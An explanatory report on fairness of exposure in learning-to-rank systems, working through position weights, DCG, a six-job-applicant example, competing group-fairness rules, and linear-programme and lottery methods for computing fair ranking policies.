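# Fairness of exposure in learning to rank: policy-gradient training under group-fairness constraints

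## What does a ranking give to the items it ranks?

People look mostly at the top of a list, so the order of items in systems such as search engines, job sites, online shops and news feeds largely determines which ones get noticed. Fairness of exposure requires the system to divide this attention among the items, or among groups of items, by a stated rule, usually in proportion to how well they answer the user's request. Much of the later work starts from the formulation in Singh and Joachims (2018), *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*. Researchers have since built the rule into the training of ranking systems, often with policy gradients, a technique that samples a system's outputs and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This research builds on older work in information retrieval, the field that studies search.

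### Relevance, and the rule of sorting by it

A query is what the user asks for, such as words in a search box or a recruiter's request for people near New York with Python skills and three years in management. The candidate items are the pages, products or people that the system could show in reply. Relevance is how well an item answers the query. It is usually treated as a probability because people who send the same query want different things. A relevance of 0.77 means that 77% of the users who send the query would find the item relevant.

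Nobody knows these numbers beforehand, and learning to rank is the branch of machine learning that deals with this problem. Engineers describe each pairing of a query and an item by a row of numbers, such as how many query words match and how long the document is. They then collect judgments from paid raters or click logs and fit a model that puts new lists in a good order. Large systems work in two steps, since scoring every item for every query would take too long. *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* (Behzad, Devic and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system from the company's own publications, some of them several years old. A search engine first retrieves a subset of matching profiles. Learned models then score each profile, and the recruiter sees the people in decreasing order of score. The score combines an estimate of whether the person is qualified with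 an estimate of whether they will respond to the recruiter. "Relevance" in a working product can therefore differ considerably from quality, since a superb engineer who ignores messages can have low relevance.

Sorting by decreasing probability of relevance is called the Probability Ranking Principle. Robertson (1977), in *The Probability Ranking Principle in IR*, showed that the principle holds under certain assumptions and fails without them. The main weakness he found is that it considers each document independently of the rest. If ten copies of one news story are all highly relevant, for instance, the principle puts all ten at the top, though only the first gives the reader anything new. Most work on fair exposure keeps the independence assumption and criticizes the principle for a different reason.

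### Position weights, exposure and DCG

The position weight $v_j$ is the share of users who look at position $j$. Researchers often use $v_j = 1/\log_2(1+j)$, which gives the first six positions weights of 1, 0.631, 0.5, 0.431, 0.387 and 0.356. The logarithm is a convenient smooth curve, not a measurement of eye movements. Singh and Joachims use it in their examples and note that a designer can substitute measured weights.

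An item's exposure is its expected position weight. If the system always shows the same list, exposure is the weight of the item's position in that list.

The same weights also measure how good a list is for the user. Discounted cumulative gain (DCG) multiplies each item's relevance by the weight of its position and adds up the products. A variant for graded labels replaces the relevance $r$ with $2^r - 1$, which changes nothing when the labels are 0 and 1. DCG values from different queries aren't comparable, because some queries have more good answers than others. Normalised DCG (NDCG) divides DCG by the highest value that any ordering of the same items could reach, so a perfect list scores 1.

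Sorting by relevance maximises DCG. If a less relevant item sits above a more relevant one, swapping them raises DCG by the difference in their position weights times the difference in their relevance. Both differences are positive, so a swap can improve any ranking that isn't sorted by relevance. The argument works for any weights that fall with position.

The swap can move a lot of exposure even when that product is small, because the exposure it moves equals the difference in weights, regardless of the difference in relevance. If the first two places go to items with relevance 0.80 and 0.79, putting the better one first gains the user 0.0037 of DCG and shifts 0.369 of exposure from one item to the other.

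### Six job applicants

Singh and Joachims illustrate this with a website that shows employers six applicants for a software engineering job. The three men have relevance 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and the three women 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. The Probability Ranking Principle produces this list:

| Position | Position weight | Applicant | Relevance | Weight × relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | man | 0.80 | 0.800 |
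| 2 | 0.631 | man | 0.79 | 0.498 |
| 3 | 0.500 | man | 0.78 | 0.390 |
| 4 | 0.431 | woman | 0.77 | 0.332 |
| 5 | 0.387 | woman | 0.76 | 0.294 |
| 6 | 0.356 | woman | 0.75 | 0.267 |

The men average 0.710 of exposure and the women 0.391, which is 45% less. Their average relevance differs by 0.03, or about 4%.

Singh and Joachims put the gap at "30% less exposure", and the figure has caused some confusion. It matches a different quantity, the gap between the two groups' shares of all the exposure on the page. The men hold 64.5% of the total and the women 35.5%, a difference of 29 percentage points. Per person, the women get 45% less. (The base of the logarithm cannot explain the discrepancy, because it cancels out of both calculations.)

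The sorted list's usefulness to employers, measured by DCG, is 2.581. Placing all three women above all three men, while keeping the order within each group, lowers DCG to 2.553, an NDCG of 0.989. Employers would therefore lose about 1% if the groups were swapped, while the 45% exposure gap would reverse to favor the women.

Singh and Joachims note that men's 0.03 advantage might exist only because 3% of the employers are biased against women. If so, the bias of those few employers causes women to lose much of their visibility with all employers when the list is sorted by relevance. Singh and Joachims set this problem aside because their framework takes relevance as given.

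### Why one list cannot split attention evenly

A fairer fixed list doesn't fully solve the problem, because two applicants can't both be first. Even if they are nearly equal, the one ranked first gets a weight of 1 and the one ranked second gets 0.631, or 37% less.

With six applicants, a designer can make the groups' exposure more even but still not equal. The most even fixed arrangement gives one group positions 1, 5 and 6 and the other positions 2, 3 and 4. Their average exposures are then 0.581 and 0.521, a gap of about 10%, and someone has to decide which group gets the higher average. Within the first group, the person in position 1 still gets almost three times the exposure of each of the other two.

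If the website tosses a fair coin for each employer and shows the men-first list on heads and the women-first list on tails, each group's expected exposure is 0.551, halfway between 0.710 and 0.391. Expected NDCG is 0.994, so the even split lowers ranking quality for employers by about half a percent. A biased coin can produce any division of exposure between those of the two lists. If the men come first three times out of four, they average 0.631 and the women 0.471.

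Such a rule is called a stochastic ranking, or a ranking policy: for each query, it gives a probability to every possible ordering of the items. A deterministic ranker is the special case that puts all the probability on one ordering. Six items have 720 orderings, which sounds unmanageable, but exposure and expected DCG depend only on the 36 numbers $P_{ij}$, the probability that item $i$ lands in position $j$. Item $i$'s exposure is

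$$\text{Exposure}(i) = \sum_j P_{ij}\, v_j .$$

Rankers that learn their policy from data commonly use the Plackett-Luce model, which fills the positions one at a time by weighted random draws.

The coin toss equalises exposure only on average. An employer who searches once sees one list, with one group on top. If ten employers search, the split will be 8 to 2 or worse about 11% of the time, so a rare query may never reach an even split. Reshuffling can also cause harm. Behzad and colleagues repeated identical LinkedIn searches over five days and found that some demographic groups moved around in the rankings more than others, which matters because staying visible for several days can affect whether a recruiter picks someone. Singh and Joachims suggest tying the random draw to the user's identity, so that the same person repeating a query gets the same list. This makes the results stable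 for each recruiter, but exposure can still be uneven when few recruiters search.

### Who the groups are

Discrimination law protects groups defined by traits such as sex, race, age, disability, religion or national origin. Singh and Joachims use the term "protected group" more broadly. Their groups can also be news stories from the same source or products from the same manufacturer, since a website may have obligations to those groups too. A group can even be a single item, in which case the fairness constraint applies to individuals.

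Exposure matters to different groups for different reasons. A job applicant or a person letting a flat needs it to earn a living. A publisher needs it to reach interested readers, a concern that also appears in the older policy debate about whether search engines should be neutral. The European Union's antitrust fine on Google came out of a dispute over who gets exposure. Sometimes the viewer is harmed. Someone who searches for pictures of a "CEO" may take the results as a rough sample of the world, but sorting by relevance can return nearly all men even when users' own idea of relevance matches the true proportions. The share of exposure each group should get depends on what the designer counts as merit.

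### What a position is worth

The value of a high position is hard to measure because good items tend to rank high already. The cleanest evidence for job applicants comes from *Sponsored Advertising in Labor Markets* (Filippas, Horton and colleagues, 2025), which reports an experiment on a large online marketplace for remote work in September and October 2021. Workers could bid for three places at the top of an employer's list of applications. The platform randomly divided 106,788 employers into groups. Some saw the winning bidders on top with no label, and others saw the ordinary order, as if nobody had bid.

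Top placement alone raised a worker's chance of an interview by 20.3% and of a hire by 32.5%. Randomisation was important for isolating this effect, because bidders were already twice as likely as other workers to get the job where bids had no effect on the list. A simple comparison would have greatly overstated the effect of position. The total number of hires did not change. At least in that market, greater exposure for some applicants led employers to hire them in place of others, and the chance of a hire for workers who had not bid fell from 1.5% to about 1.3%.

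The average job drew about 20 applications. Under the logarithmic weights, moving from a random place in a list of 20 to one of the top three doubles a worker's exposure, but hires rose by only a third. This may be partly because bidders already ranked fairly high and employers choosing whom to hire probably read further down than people searching the web.

Position has a similar effect on hotels. *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives* (Greminger, 2022) used 51,510 searches from 2012 and 2013 in which the travel site Expedia had shown hotels in random order. Moving a hotel from the middle of the list to the top raised its chance of a click by 1.82 percentage points, about 40% of the average, and its chance of a booking by about 38% of the average. These estimates assume that position has a linear effect, but clicks fall off along a curve, so they may well understate the gain at the very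 top. Cheaper hotels and more appealing ones gained more from a high position. A single weight per position is therefore enough to describe how much attention an item gets, but not how much the item gains from it.

On a web results page, an item's position depends on which elements are counted. *AllSERP* (Edmonds, 2026) analysed 2,776 recorded search sessions on Google result pages from 2022 and 2023. When only ordinary results are counted, the first one received the final click 37.4% of the time. When everything in the main column is counted, including ads, the top slot received it 18.5% of the time and the second 23.3%. Users looked at nearly every carousel of ads at the top of a page, but only 10% of the clicks went there. Position weights represent how much users look at a slot, which can differ from how often they click on it.

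Exposure does not always match outcomes for job applicants either, which is the most serious worry about using exposure to measure fairness. In *Does fair ranking lead to fair recruitment outcomes?*, Fabris, Rus and colleagues (2025) had 142 crowdworkers shortlist fictional candidates. The chosen candidates came from the bottom half of the list 31% of the time when the applicants were similar and 18% when they varied widely, compared with the 50% expected if order had no effect. The researchers also built two mirror-image orderings, one favouring European candidates and the other favouring non-Europeans by the same amount of exposure. In the settings where participants relied most on position, non-Europeans were 41% less likely than Europeans to be shortlisted under the first ordering, but only equally likely under the second. A ranker that equalised exposure exactly could therefore still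 leave one group less likely to be shortlisted.

Items with equal exposure can also earn different amounts. *Beyond Exposure* (2026) gives the example of restaurants, where a showing to nearby users at dinner time may bring in more than the same showing in mid-afternoon. A ranking can only divide the attention that reaches it. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) followed the browsing of 900 people for a month. Users clicked a search result on 15% of visits to Google result pages without an AI Overview, Google's machine-written summary, and on 8% of visits to pages with one. The comparison is observational, and the two kinds of page may appear for different kinds of question. If the summaries do cause the drop, publishers at every rank lose readers, and reordering the links would not bring those readers back.

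## What does exposure in proportion to merit require?

A designer who wants attention to follow a stated rule still has to pick the rule. Singh and Joachims worked out three in their 2018 paper, all of which compare the averages of two groups. Write $e_i$ for the exposure of item $i$ and $u_i$ for its relevance. The average exposure, average relevance and expected clicks per item of a group $G$ are then

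$$E(G)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i\in G} e_i,\qquad U(G)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i\in G} u_i,\qquad C(G)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i\in G} e_i u_i .$$

The formula for clicks assumes that users click on an item exactly when they look at it and find it relevant.

| Rule | Requirement | Name in the 2018 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Equal exposure | $E(G_0)=E(G_1)$ | demographic parity |
| Merit-proportional exposure | $E(G_0)/U(G_0)=E(G_1)/U(G_1)$ | disparate treatment |
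| Clicks proportional to merit | $C(G_0)/U(G_0)=C(G_1)/U(G_1)$ | disparate impact |

The names in the last column come from discrimination law and fit the measures badly. Raj and Ekstrand (2020) rename the measures in *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics*, arguing that the exposure a system gives people is already an impact on them.

### What each rule assumes

Equal exposure ignores relevance, so it still works when nobody has judged relevance or when the judgments are suspect. Raj and Ekstrand add that a gap in exposure can be a sign that the relevance data are themselves unfair. But equal exposure makes rankings less useful to employers when the groups really differ in relevance. Singh and Joachims return to the six job applicants, now giving the men relevances of 0.82, 0.81 and 0.80 and the women 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. Equal exposure then puts someone unsuitable in roughly every second place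 and lowers DCG by at least 21%.

Yadav, Du and Joachims (2021), in *Policy-Gradient Training of Fair and Unbiased Ranking Functions*, argue for basing exposure on merit, using the example of a streaming service that carries 30 films from each of three studios. The first studio's films all have relevance 0.70, the second's 0.69, and the third's 0.10. Near-equal exposure seems right for the first two studios, but few people would extend it to the third.

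Merit-proportional exposure applies one formula to all three studios, but it assumes the relevance scores are accurate. The survey *Fairness in Ranking* (2021) notes that most definitions that use merit make the same assumption. In the original example, if the women's 0.03 deficit in relevance comes from biased employers, the rule still gives the women 4% less exposure than the men, compared with 45% less in the sorted list.

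The rule also assumes that exposure matters equally for every item. *Equity vs. Equality* (2026) objects that providers need different things from a platform, and proposes comparing each provider's gains in exposure and purchases with a target set for that provider. *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness* (2026) raises a related problem for matching platforms, where the items are people who can leave. Fair exposure helps retain them only when the fair target happens to match what would make them stay.

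Clicks proportional to merit looks like the strictest of the rules, since clicks and purchases are closer to income than attention is. The algebra shows something odd, though. Relevance appears in both the clicks and the merit, so

$$\frac{C(G)}{U(G)}=\frac{\sum_{i\in G}u_i e_i}{\sum_{i\in G}u_i},$$

which is just the group's average exposure with the more relevant members counted more heavily. If all members of a group are equally relevant, the rule is the same as equal exposure. With the women at 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, a site that alternates between a men-first and a women-first list has to put the men on top only 57% of the time, though they are 40 times as relevant. Singh and Joachims themselves doubt that the rule makes sense for individuals, because it would mean ranking everyone at random.

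A designer might choose the click rule, which makes clicks proportional to merit, over merit-proportional exposure, under which a group with twice the relevance gets twice the exposure and so four times the clicks. Anyone who thinks that twice the merit should earn twice the income has a reason to prefer the click rule, though it lowers ranking quality about as much as equal exposure does.

### The six applicants under each rule

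In the original example, dividing each group's exposure in the sorted list by its average relevance gives 0.710/0.79 = 0.899 for the men and 0.391/0.76 = 0.515 for the women, a disparity of 0.38. As a ratio it is 1.75. (Singh and Joachims print 1.7483, which fits slightly higher relevances.)

The site can repair this with a biased coin that chooses between the men-first and the women-first list. The two groups' averages always add up to 1.102, because the page has a fixed amount of attention. Splitting that sum in the ratio 0.79 to 0.76 gives the men 0.561 and the women 0.540. If the men come first with probability $p$, their exposure is $0.391+0.319\,p$, so $p$ must be 0.53. The same calculation works for the other rules:

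| Rule | Men, sorted list | Women, sorted list | How often men come first in a fair mix | Loss of DCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal exposure | 0.710 | 0.391 | 50% | 0.56% |
| Merit-proportional exposure | 0.899 | 0.515 | 53% | 0.52% |
| Clicks proportional to merit | 0.712 | 0.392 | 50% | 0.56% |

The rules hardly differ here because the applicants are so similar. A site could reach proportionality with a smaller loss of DCG than the 53/47 mix causes. If it alternated men and women down the page, starting with a man 57% of the time and with a woman otherwise, it would lose only 0.40% of DCG. A linear programme, the subject of the next section, finds such solutions automatically.

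All these mixes are fair only between groups. Under the 53/47 mix, the best-placed man gets an exposure of 0.73 and the third man 0.43, though their relevance differs by 0.02. The alternating mix loses less utility but is more unequal, with exposures of 0.84 and 0.37. Singh and Joachims noticed this problem and suggested adding constraints for further groups, down to groups of one. *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness* (2026) warns that a method can still improve parity between groups while concentrating exposure on a few members of each.

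### When no ranking is proportional

Suppose a page has two items, with relevance 0.9 and 0.3. Proportionality would give the better item three times the exposure of the other. But the top position has weight 1 and the next has 0.631, so the ratio can't exceed 1/0.631 = 1.58, however unequal the merits. Randomising between the two orders only brings the exposures closer together.

Groups have the same kind of ceiling. With three men and three women, the ratio of average exposures can't go above 0.710/0.391 = 1.82. In general, the ceiling is the average weight of the top $|G_0|$ positions divided by the average weight of the rest. (Singh and Joachims print sums instead of averages, which is right only when the groups are the same size.) The ceiling is too low even for the film studios. The studio at 0.10 deserves about a seventh as much exposure as the others, but in a list of all 90 films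 with logarithmic weights, its films get about two thirds as much even if they all come last. With the steeper weights in Yadav and colleagues' experiments, $1/k$ at position $k$, the studio's films would still get about a sixth as much.

Singh and Joachims point out that the range widens if the page includes items from neither group. In the two-item example, position 7 has a weight of 1/3, so placing five irrelevant items between the better item and the weaker one would make exposure proportional. Users would lose 8% of DCG, the weaker item would lose nearly half its exposure, and the better item would gain nothing, which suggests that something is wrong with insisting on exact proportionality.

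### The one-sided measure

Singh and Joachims (2019), in *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking*, drop half of the requirement. They let merit $M$ be any non-negative function of relevance and write the disparity for a query as

$$D=\max\left(0,\ \frac{E(G_+)}{M(G_+)}-\frac{E(G_-)}{M(G_-)}\right),$$

where $G_+$ is the group with more merit on average. The disparity is positive only if the better group gets more than its share. They define a version for individual items in the same way, averaging over all pairs in which one item has at least as much merit as the other.

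On the page with relevances 0.9 and 0.3, the sorted list gives the better item $1/0.9=1.11$ units of exposure per unit of relevance and the other item $0.631/0.3=2.10$. The first ratio minus the second is negative, so the disparity is zero and the page needs no filler. On the six applicants, the sorted list still has a disparity of 0.38.

The women-first list also scores zero on the disparity measure, even though it gives the women 82% more exposure than the men, who have slightly more merit. Singh and Joachims rely on the utility term to prevent this, arguing that a ranker trained for utility already tends to put the more relevant group on top. They are right if the optimisation is exact, because pushing the men below their fair share lowers DCG and leaves the disparity at zero, so the best policy never does it. But the incentive is weak, since putting all the women first lowers DCG by only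 1.1%, a difference that noise in training could easily hide.

The group that the measure protects can also switch abruptly. If each woman's relevance rose by 0.04, the women would average 0.80 against the men's 0.79 and become the group with more merit. A site that always showed all the men first would then have a disparity of zero, and the only penalty in training would be a 0.4% drop in the utility term. The one-sided form is therefore reasonable as a training penalty alongside utility, but an auditor who reports it alone could certify a plainly unfair list. The signed difference between the two ratios is safer for auditing. Schumacher, Sikdar and colleagues (2022), in *Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings*, proved that it shows which group is disadvantaged when all candidates are equally relevant.

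### Choices that change the verdict

Two people can agree that exposure should be proportional to merit and still disagree about whether a given ranker is fair. Raj and Ekstrand scored scholarly search engines and four book recommenders with several fairness measures. Measures that agreed on one data set often disagreed on another, and they did not order the systems consistently. The disagreement comes partly from differences in the measures' weights and goals, and partly from details that seem minor.

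The merit function is the largest of these. Singh and Joachims offer relevance, its square or its square root, depending on the application. The table gives how often the more relevant group must come first in a mix of two lists, with three members in each group:

| Merit | Six applicants | Groups with relevance 0.9 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant (equal exposure) | 50% | 50% |
| Square root of relevance | 52% | 67% |
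| Relevance | 53% | 85% |
| Square of relevance | 57% | impossible |

Squaring turns a merit ratio of 1.5 into 2.25, which is above the ceiling of 1.82.

The scale on which raters record relevance also matters. For a test on news articles, Singh and Joachims took ratings from 1 to 5 and divided them by 5, so an article with the worst possible rating still had a merit of about 0.2. Subtracting 1 first would have made it zero. Schumacher and colleagues added constants to the relevance scores of Wikipedia articles for five queries, and for two of them the result switched from favouring one group to the other. For example, if two groups of three have relevance 0.9 and 0.45, the sorted list gives the better group too little exposure (a ratio of 1.82 against a merit ratio of 2). Adding 0.5 to every score lowers the merit ratio to 1.47, so the same list now gives that group too much. Multiplying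 every score by 5 doesn't change the ratio form of the measure, but it divides the difference form by 5, so the six applicants' 0.38 becomes 0.077.

Some researchers avoid the formula by choosing a target exposure for each item directly. *Introducing the Expohedron for Efficient Pareto-optimal Fairness-Utility Amortizations in Repeated Rankings* (2022) does this and gives the example of a target equal to a constant plus a multiple of relevance. Raj and Ekstrand recommend a different target, the exposure items get when more relevant items always come first and only items of equal relevance are shuffled. For the six applicants, this produces the sorted list, with all the men on top. If raters had marked all six as "relevant", each applicant would get the same exposure, 0.551. The target therefore depends heavily on how finely people grade relevance.

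When groups differ in size, the designer must decide whether equal exposure means equal per member or equal per group. *Estimation of Fair Ranking Metrics with Incomplete Judgments* (2021) lists targets that divide exposure equally between groups, by the number of items in each, or by the number of relevant items in each. With two women and eight men, of whom one woman and three men are relevant, these targets would give the women 50%, 20% or 25% of the exposure. The women cannot get 50%, because the top two places on a page of ten hold only 36% of the exposure.

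A group's ratio of exposure to merit is the same whether both are averaged or totaled, because group size cancels. But the choice can change which group counts as having more merit, and the one-sided measure depends on that. For example, eight men with merit 0.5 each have a higher total than two women with merit 0.9 each, but a lower average.

Exposure measures can also make a small group look better treated than it is. If one of ten equally relevant candidates belongs to a minority, ranking that person last gives an exposure difference (minority minus majority) of −0.18, while ranking them first gives +0.61. Schumacher and colleagues found this asymmetry across the exposure measures, and advise caution where a small minority already faces discrimination.

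If no item in a group is relevant, the group's merit is zero and the ratio is undefined. Singh and Joachims leave such items out of their individual measure. The alternative is to compare the products $M(G_1)\,E(G_0)$ and $M(G_0)\,E(G_1)$. Yadav and colleagues adopted this form because they had to estimate merit from clicks, and Oosterhuis, Jagerman and colleagues (2026), in *Exposure-Based Reinforcement Learning to Rank*, list a version for individual items next to the ratio form. The product form avoids division by zero, but exact proportionality can still be infeasible. With relevances 1 and 0, the sorted list still has a difference of 0.631, because the irrelevant item receives exposure in second place. The product form also equals the difference of ratios times both merits, so it gives less weight to queries where little is relevant.

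### One query or many

The remaining choice is whether to test fairness for each query alone or on average across queries. *What's in a Query* (Balagopalan, Wang et al., 2025) explains the appeal of averaging. A single fixed list often can't match attention to relevance, but a dentist who gets too little attention in one search for "good dentist" can get more in later searches. A site can therefore be fair on average without randomising any single page.

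Averaging over queries can also hide disparities between groups. Suppose a job site receives two searches. In the first, the six applicants are as before and the site always shows the men first. In the second, the relevances are reversed, so the women lead by 0.03 and always come first. The 2019 measure of Singh and Joachims treats each query separately and gives 0.38 for each. Yadav and colleagues average the signed differences over queries before squaring, so +2.08 and −2.08 cancel and the disparity is zero. That seems fine if both searches are for software engineers. If one is for a director and the other for the director's assistant, the site has a serious problem that the average hides.

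Average exposure is also a poor guide to the attention received by people who appear in few searches. Balagopalan and colleagues bound the probability that a person's attention strays far from its expected value. For a person with 100 expected views, the chance of being off by half or more is below 0.01%. At 10 expected views, the bound allows a chance of up to 74%, so it guarantees little. They therefore compare the whole distribution of attention with that of relevance, and judge a system by its worst-treated individual. For a useful class of such measures, they prove that unfairness to groups can't exceed unfairness to individuals.

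They also object that these measures count all attention as good. A dentist gains nothing from ranking high in a search for malpractice cases, yet an averaged measure could count those views as compensation for ranking low in a search for "good dentist". Balagopalan and colleagues call this fairwashing, since the ranking looks fairer than it is, and they modify the measures to account for whether a query is positive or negative.

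## How is a fair ranking computed when relevance is known?

When a designer knows the relevance of every item and wants one of these rules to hold for each query, the task is to find the ranking policy that serves users best while obeying the rule. In 2018 Singh and Joachims found a way to do this without comparing whole orderings. This works because exposure and expected DCG depend only on the probabilities $P_{ij}$ of item $i$ landing in position $j$.

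### Replacing the list with a matrix

For $N$ items these probabilities form a square matrix $P$, with a row for each item and a column for each position. Every row adds up to 1, because each item must land somewhere, and every column adds up to 1, because each position holds one item. Mathematicians call such a matrix doubly stochastic. With relevances $u_i$ and position weights $v_j$, the expected utility is

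$$U(P)=\sum_i\sum_j u_i\,P_{ij}\,v_j=\mathbf{u}^{T}P\,\mathbf{v}.$$

The relevances and weights are fixed, so this is linear in the entries of $P$. Exposure is linear in them too, so each fairness rule becomes an equation of the form $\mathbf{f}^{T}P\,\mathbf{g}=h$. For the three rules in the previous section, $\mathbf{g}$ holds the position weights and $h$ is zero. The vector $\mathbf{f}$ distinguishes the rules. For merit-proportional exposure it is

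$$f_i=\begin{cases}\dfrac{1}{|G_0|\,U(G_0)} & \text{if } i\in G_0\\[2ex] -\dfrac{1}{|G_1|\,U(G_1)} & \text{if } i\in G_1.\end{cases}$$

For the six job applicants, $f_i$ is $1/(3\times 0.79)=0.422$ for each man and $-1/(3\times 0.76)=-0.439$ for each woman. Multiplying each applicant's exposure by $f_i$ and summing gives 0.38 for the sorted list, the same disparity as before, but the constraint requires zero. Removing the merits from $\mathbf{f}$ gives the equal-exposure constraint. Multiplying each entry of the original $\mathbf{f}$ by the item's relevance gives the click rule.

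Maximising a linear formula under linear conditions is a linear programme, which standard software solves exactly. For the six applicants, the programme has 36 unknowns. If no policy can satisfy the rule, as on the page with relevances 0.9 and 0.3, the programme has no solution.

### What the best fair policy looks like

With a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ on the fairness constraint, solving the programme for the six applicants amounts to sorting them by $u_i-\lambda f_i$. Since $f_i$ is constant within each group, this is equivalent to adding the same fixed bonus to every woman's relevance score and then sorting.

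A bonus just under 0.03 still leaves the men with too much exposure, and one just over 0.03 gives the women too much. At exactly 0.03 each woman ties with a man (0.77 with 0.80, and so on), and the policy can split the exposure by randomising the order within the ties. The alternating mix from the previous section, with a man first 57% of the time, is one optimal solution. Another keeps positions 3 to 6 fixed and randomises only the top two, with the best woman first 55% of the time. Both lose 0.40% of DCG, and a solver may return either.

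### From the matrix back to lists

A user has to see an actual list, so the last step turns $P$ into a lottery. Take two items with relevance 0.8 and 0.6. Proportionality divides the total exposure of 1.631 into 0.932 and 0.699. If the better item comes first with probability $p$, its exposure is $0.631+0.369\,p$, so $p$ must be 0.816. The matrix then splits into two ordinary lists:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.816&0.184\\0.184&0.816\end{pmatrix}=0.816\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}+0.184\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

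The site shows the better item first 81.6% of the time and loses 1.2% of DCG.

Larger matrices need several rounds. Suppose items A, B and C have these probabilities:

| Item | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |

The list A, B, C uses the cells 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8. Its probability is the smallest of these, 0.5, and subtracting that from all three cells leaves one at zero. From what remains, B, A, C gets probability 0.3 and C, B, A gets 0.2. The Birkhoff-von Neumann theorem guarantees that this procedure always works, because every doubly stochastic matrix contains a list whose cells are all above zero. A decomposition never needs more than $(N-1)^2+1$ lists, or 26 for six applicants.

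### The 2018 experiments

Singh and Joachims tried the method on two small problems. For the job applicants, equal exposure used a lottery over two lists and lowered DCG by 0.42%, from 3.8193 to 3.8031. (Their DCG values are larger than those in this report's examples because they used natural logarithms, which doesn't affect the percentage.) Merit-proportional exposure needed a lottery over three lists and lowered DCG by less.

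The other problem had 25 news articles, 15 from one source and 10 from another. Sorting by relevance put the smaller source's first article in fifth place. Equal exposure moved it to first or second place, and the policy was almost deterministic below the top. Merit-proportional exposure changed little, because the sorted list nearly satisfied it already. The click rule's DCG fell between those of the other two rules.

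These tests confirm that the method works as derived, but six invented applicants and one sample of articles provide little evidence of how much fairness usually reduces ranking quality. The tests also treat relevance as known. Later experiments, described below, found that the method can produce misleading results when a trained model estimates relevance.

### Equity of Attention

*Equity of Attention* (Biega, Gummadi and Weikum, 2018) addressed the same problem at the same time, but for individuals and without a lottery. Its system shows ordinary lists and corrects the imbalance of earlier lists in later ones. The system scales the relevances in each ranking to add up to 1, and does the same for the position weights. For each person $i$, it keeps running totals of attention received, $A_i$, and relevance, $R_i$. Unfairness is $\sum_i |A_i-R_i|$. For each new request, the system picks the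 list that minimizes this sum while keeping the list's NDCG above a threshold $\theta$.

For example, suppose two people, A and B, have relevance 0.6 and 0.4, and first place gets all the attention. Ranking A first leaves a total gap between attention and relevance of 0.8, while ranking B first leaves 1.2, so A goes first. In the second round, B's shortfall is large enough to put B first. Over five rounds, first place goes to A, B, A, B, A, and the gap ends at exactly zero. But a list with B first has an NDCG of only 0.62, so any minimum NDCG above that would block the correction.

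Finding the best list is an integer programme, which is a linear programme whose unknowns must be whole numbers, a restriction that makes it much harder to solve. Each unknown is 1 if a given candidate takes a given position and 0 otherwise. Biega and colleagues used Airbnb listings from three cities, and the 4,529 listings in Hong Kong alone would require 20.5 million unknowns. They therefore re-ranked only 100 candidates at a time, combining the most relevant ones with those furthest behind in attention.

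When one Airbnb ranking was repeated 20,000 times, sorting by relevance increased unfairness by the same amount each time, while re-ranking without a quality threshold kept it from growing. With a threshold, unfairness sometimes started growing again because no neglected candidate on the shortlist could be placed first without breaking the threshold. In a synthetic test where relevance fell exponentially and only first place got attention, any threshold of 0.5 or more left the sorted order unchanged. On a question-and-answer site, where each author appeared in few rankings, attention took longer to even out.

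### What the method needs

Both methods need relevance estimates from another source, which is why *Learning to Rank with Top-K Fairness* (2025) classes the linear programme as post-processing. Errors in those estimates affect both the utility and the constraint, so the programme's exact solution may not be optimal for the true relevances.

Singh, Kempe and Joachims (2021) adapted the programme to uncertain merit in *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty*. They require a person's chance of being ranked in the top $k$ to be at least a fraction $\phi$ of the probability that the person really belongs there. If applicant A has a 60% chance of being better than applicant B, full fairness ($\phi=1$) puts A first 60% of the time and B first 40%. The condition is linear in $P$, so the same software can solve the new programme. They also used the method in a paper recommender at a 2020 data-mining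 conference, where half of the users received the fairer rankings. They report that high levels of fairness reduce utility only slightly.

Group constraints also require every candidate's group label when the system serves the ranking, because $\mathbf{f}$ depends on it. A job site that doesn't record applicants' gender therefore can't apply a gender constraint. Equity of Attention doesn't need group labels, but it has to keep totals for everyone it ranks.

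Using the matrix also requires that attention depend only on position. If users stop reading once they find a good result, an item's exposure depends on the items ranked above it, and $P$ doesn't contain that information. *Pareto-Optimal Fairness-Utility Amortizations in Rankings with a DBN Exposure Model* (2022) gives a method for computing lotteries under such a model.

Like the earlier coin toss, the lottery is fair only on average. In the solution that randomises the top two applicants, one list favours the men by 0.17 on the disparity measure and the other favours the women by 0.14, so no employer sees a list with zero disparity. In *Scoring Is Not Enough*, Singh, Kash and Ohannessian (2026) prefer to measure unfairness in each list and then average, because each search produces only one list. Opposite disparities then don't cancel, and $P$ alone doesn't determine the measured unfairness.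 They look for good lists with beam search, which builds a list from the top down and keeps several promising partial lists at each step. In their tests, it often came close to the result of checking every ordering.

### Making it fast

*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) still presents the matrix followed by the decomposition as the common approach, but it is slow. A search engine has to solve a new programme with $N^2$ unknowns for every query. *Introducing the Expohedron for Efficient Pareto-optimal Fairness-Utility Amortizations in Repeated Rankings* measured the average time per query on a laptop in 2022, using queries with fewer than 100 items:

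| Step | Scholarly search (TREC) | Web search (MSLR) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear programme | 0.09 s | 2.1 s |
| Birkhoff-von Neumann decomposition | 2.3 s | 29 s |
| Best fair point, expohedron | 0.001 s | 0.002 s |
| Decomposition, expohedron | 0.07 s | 0.54 s |

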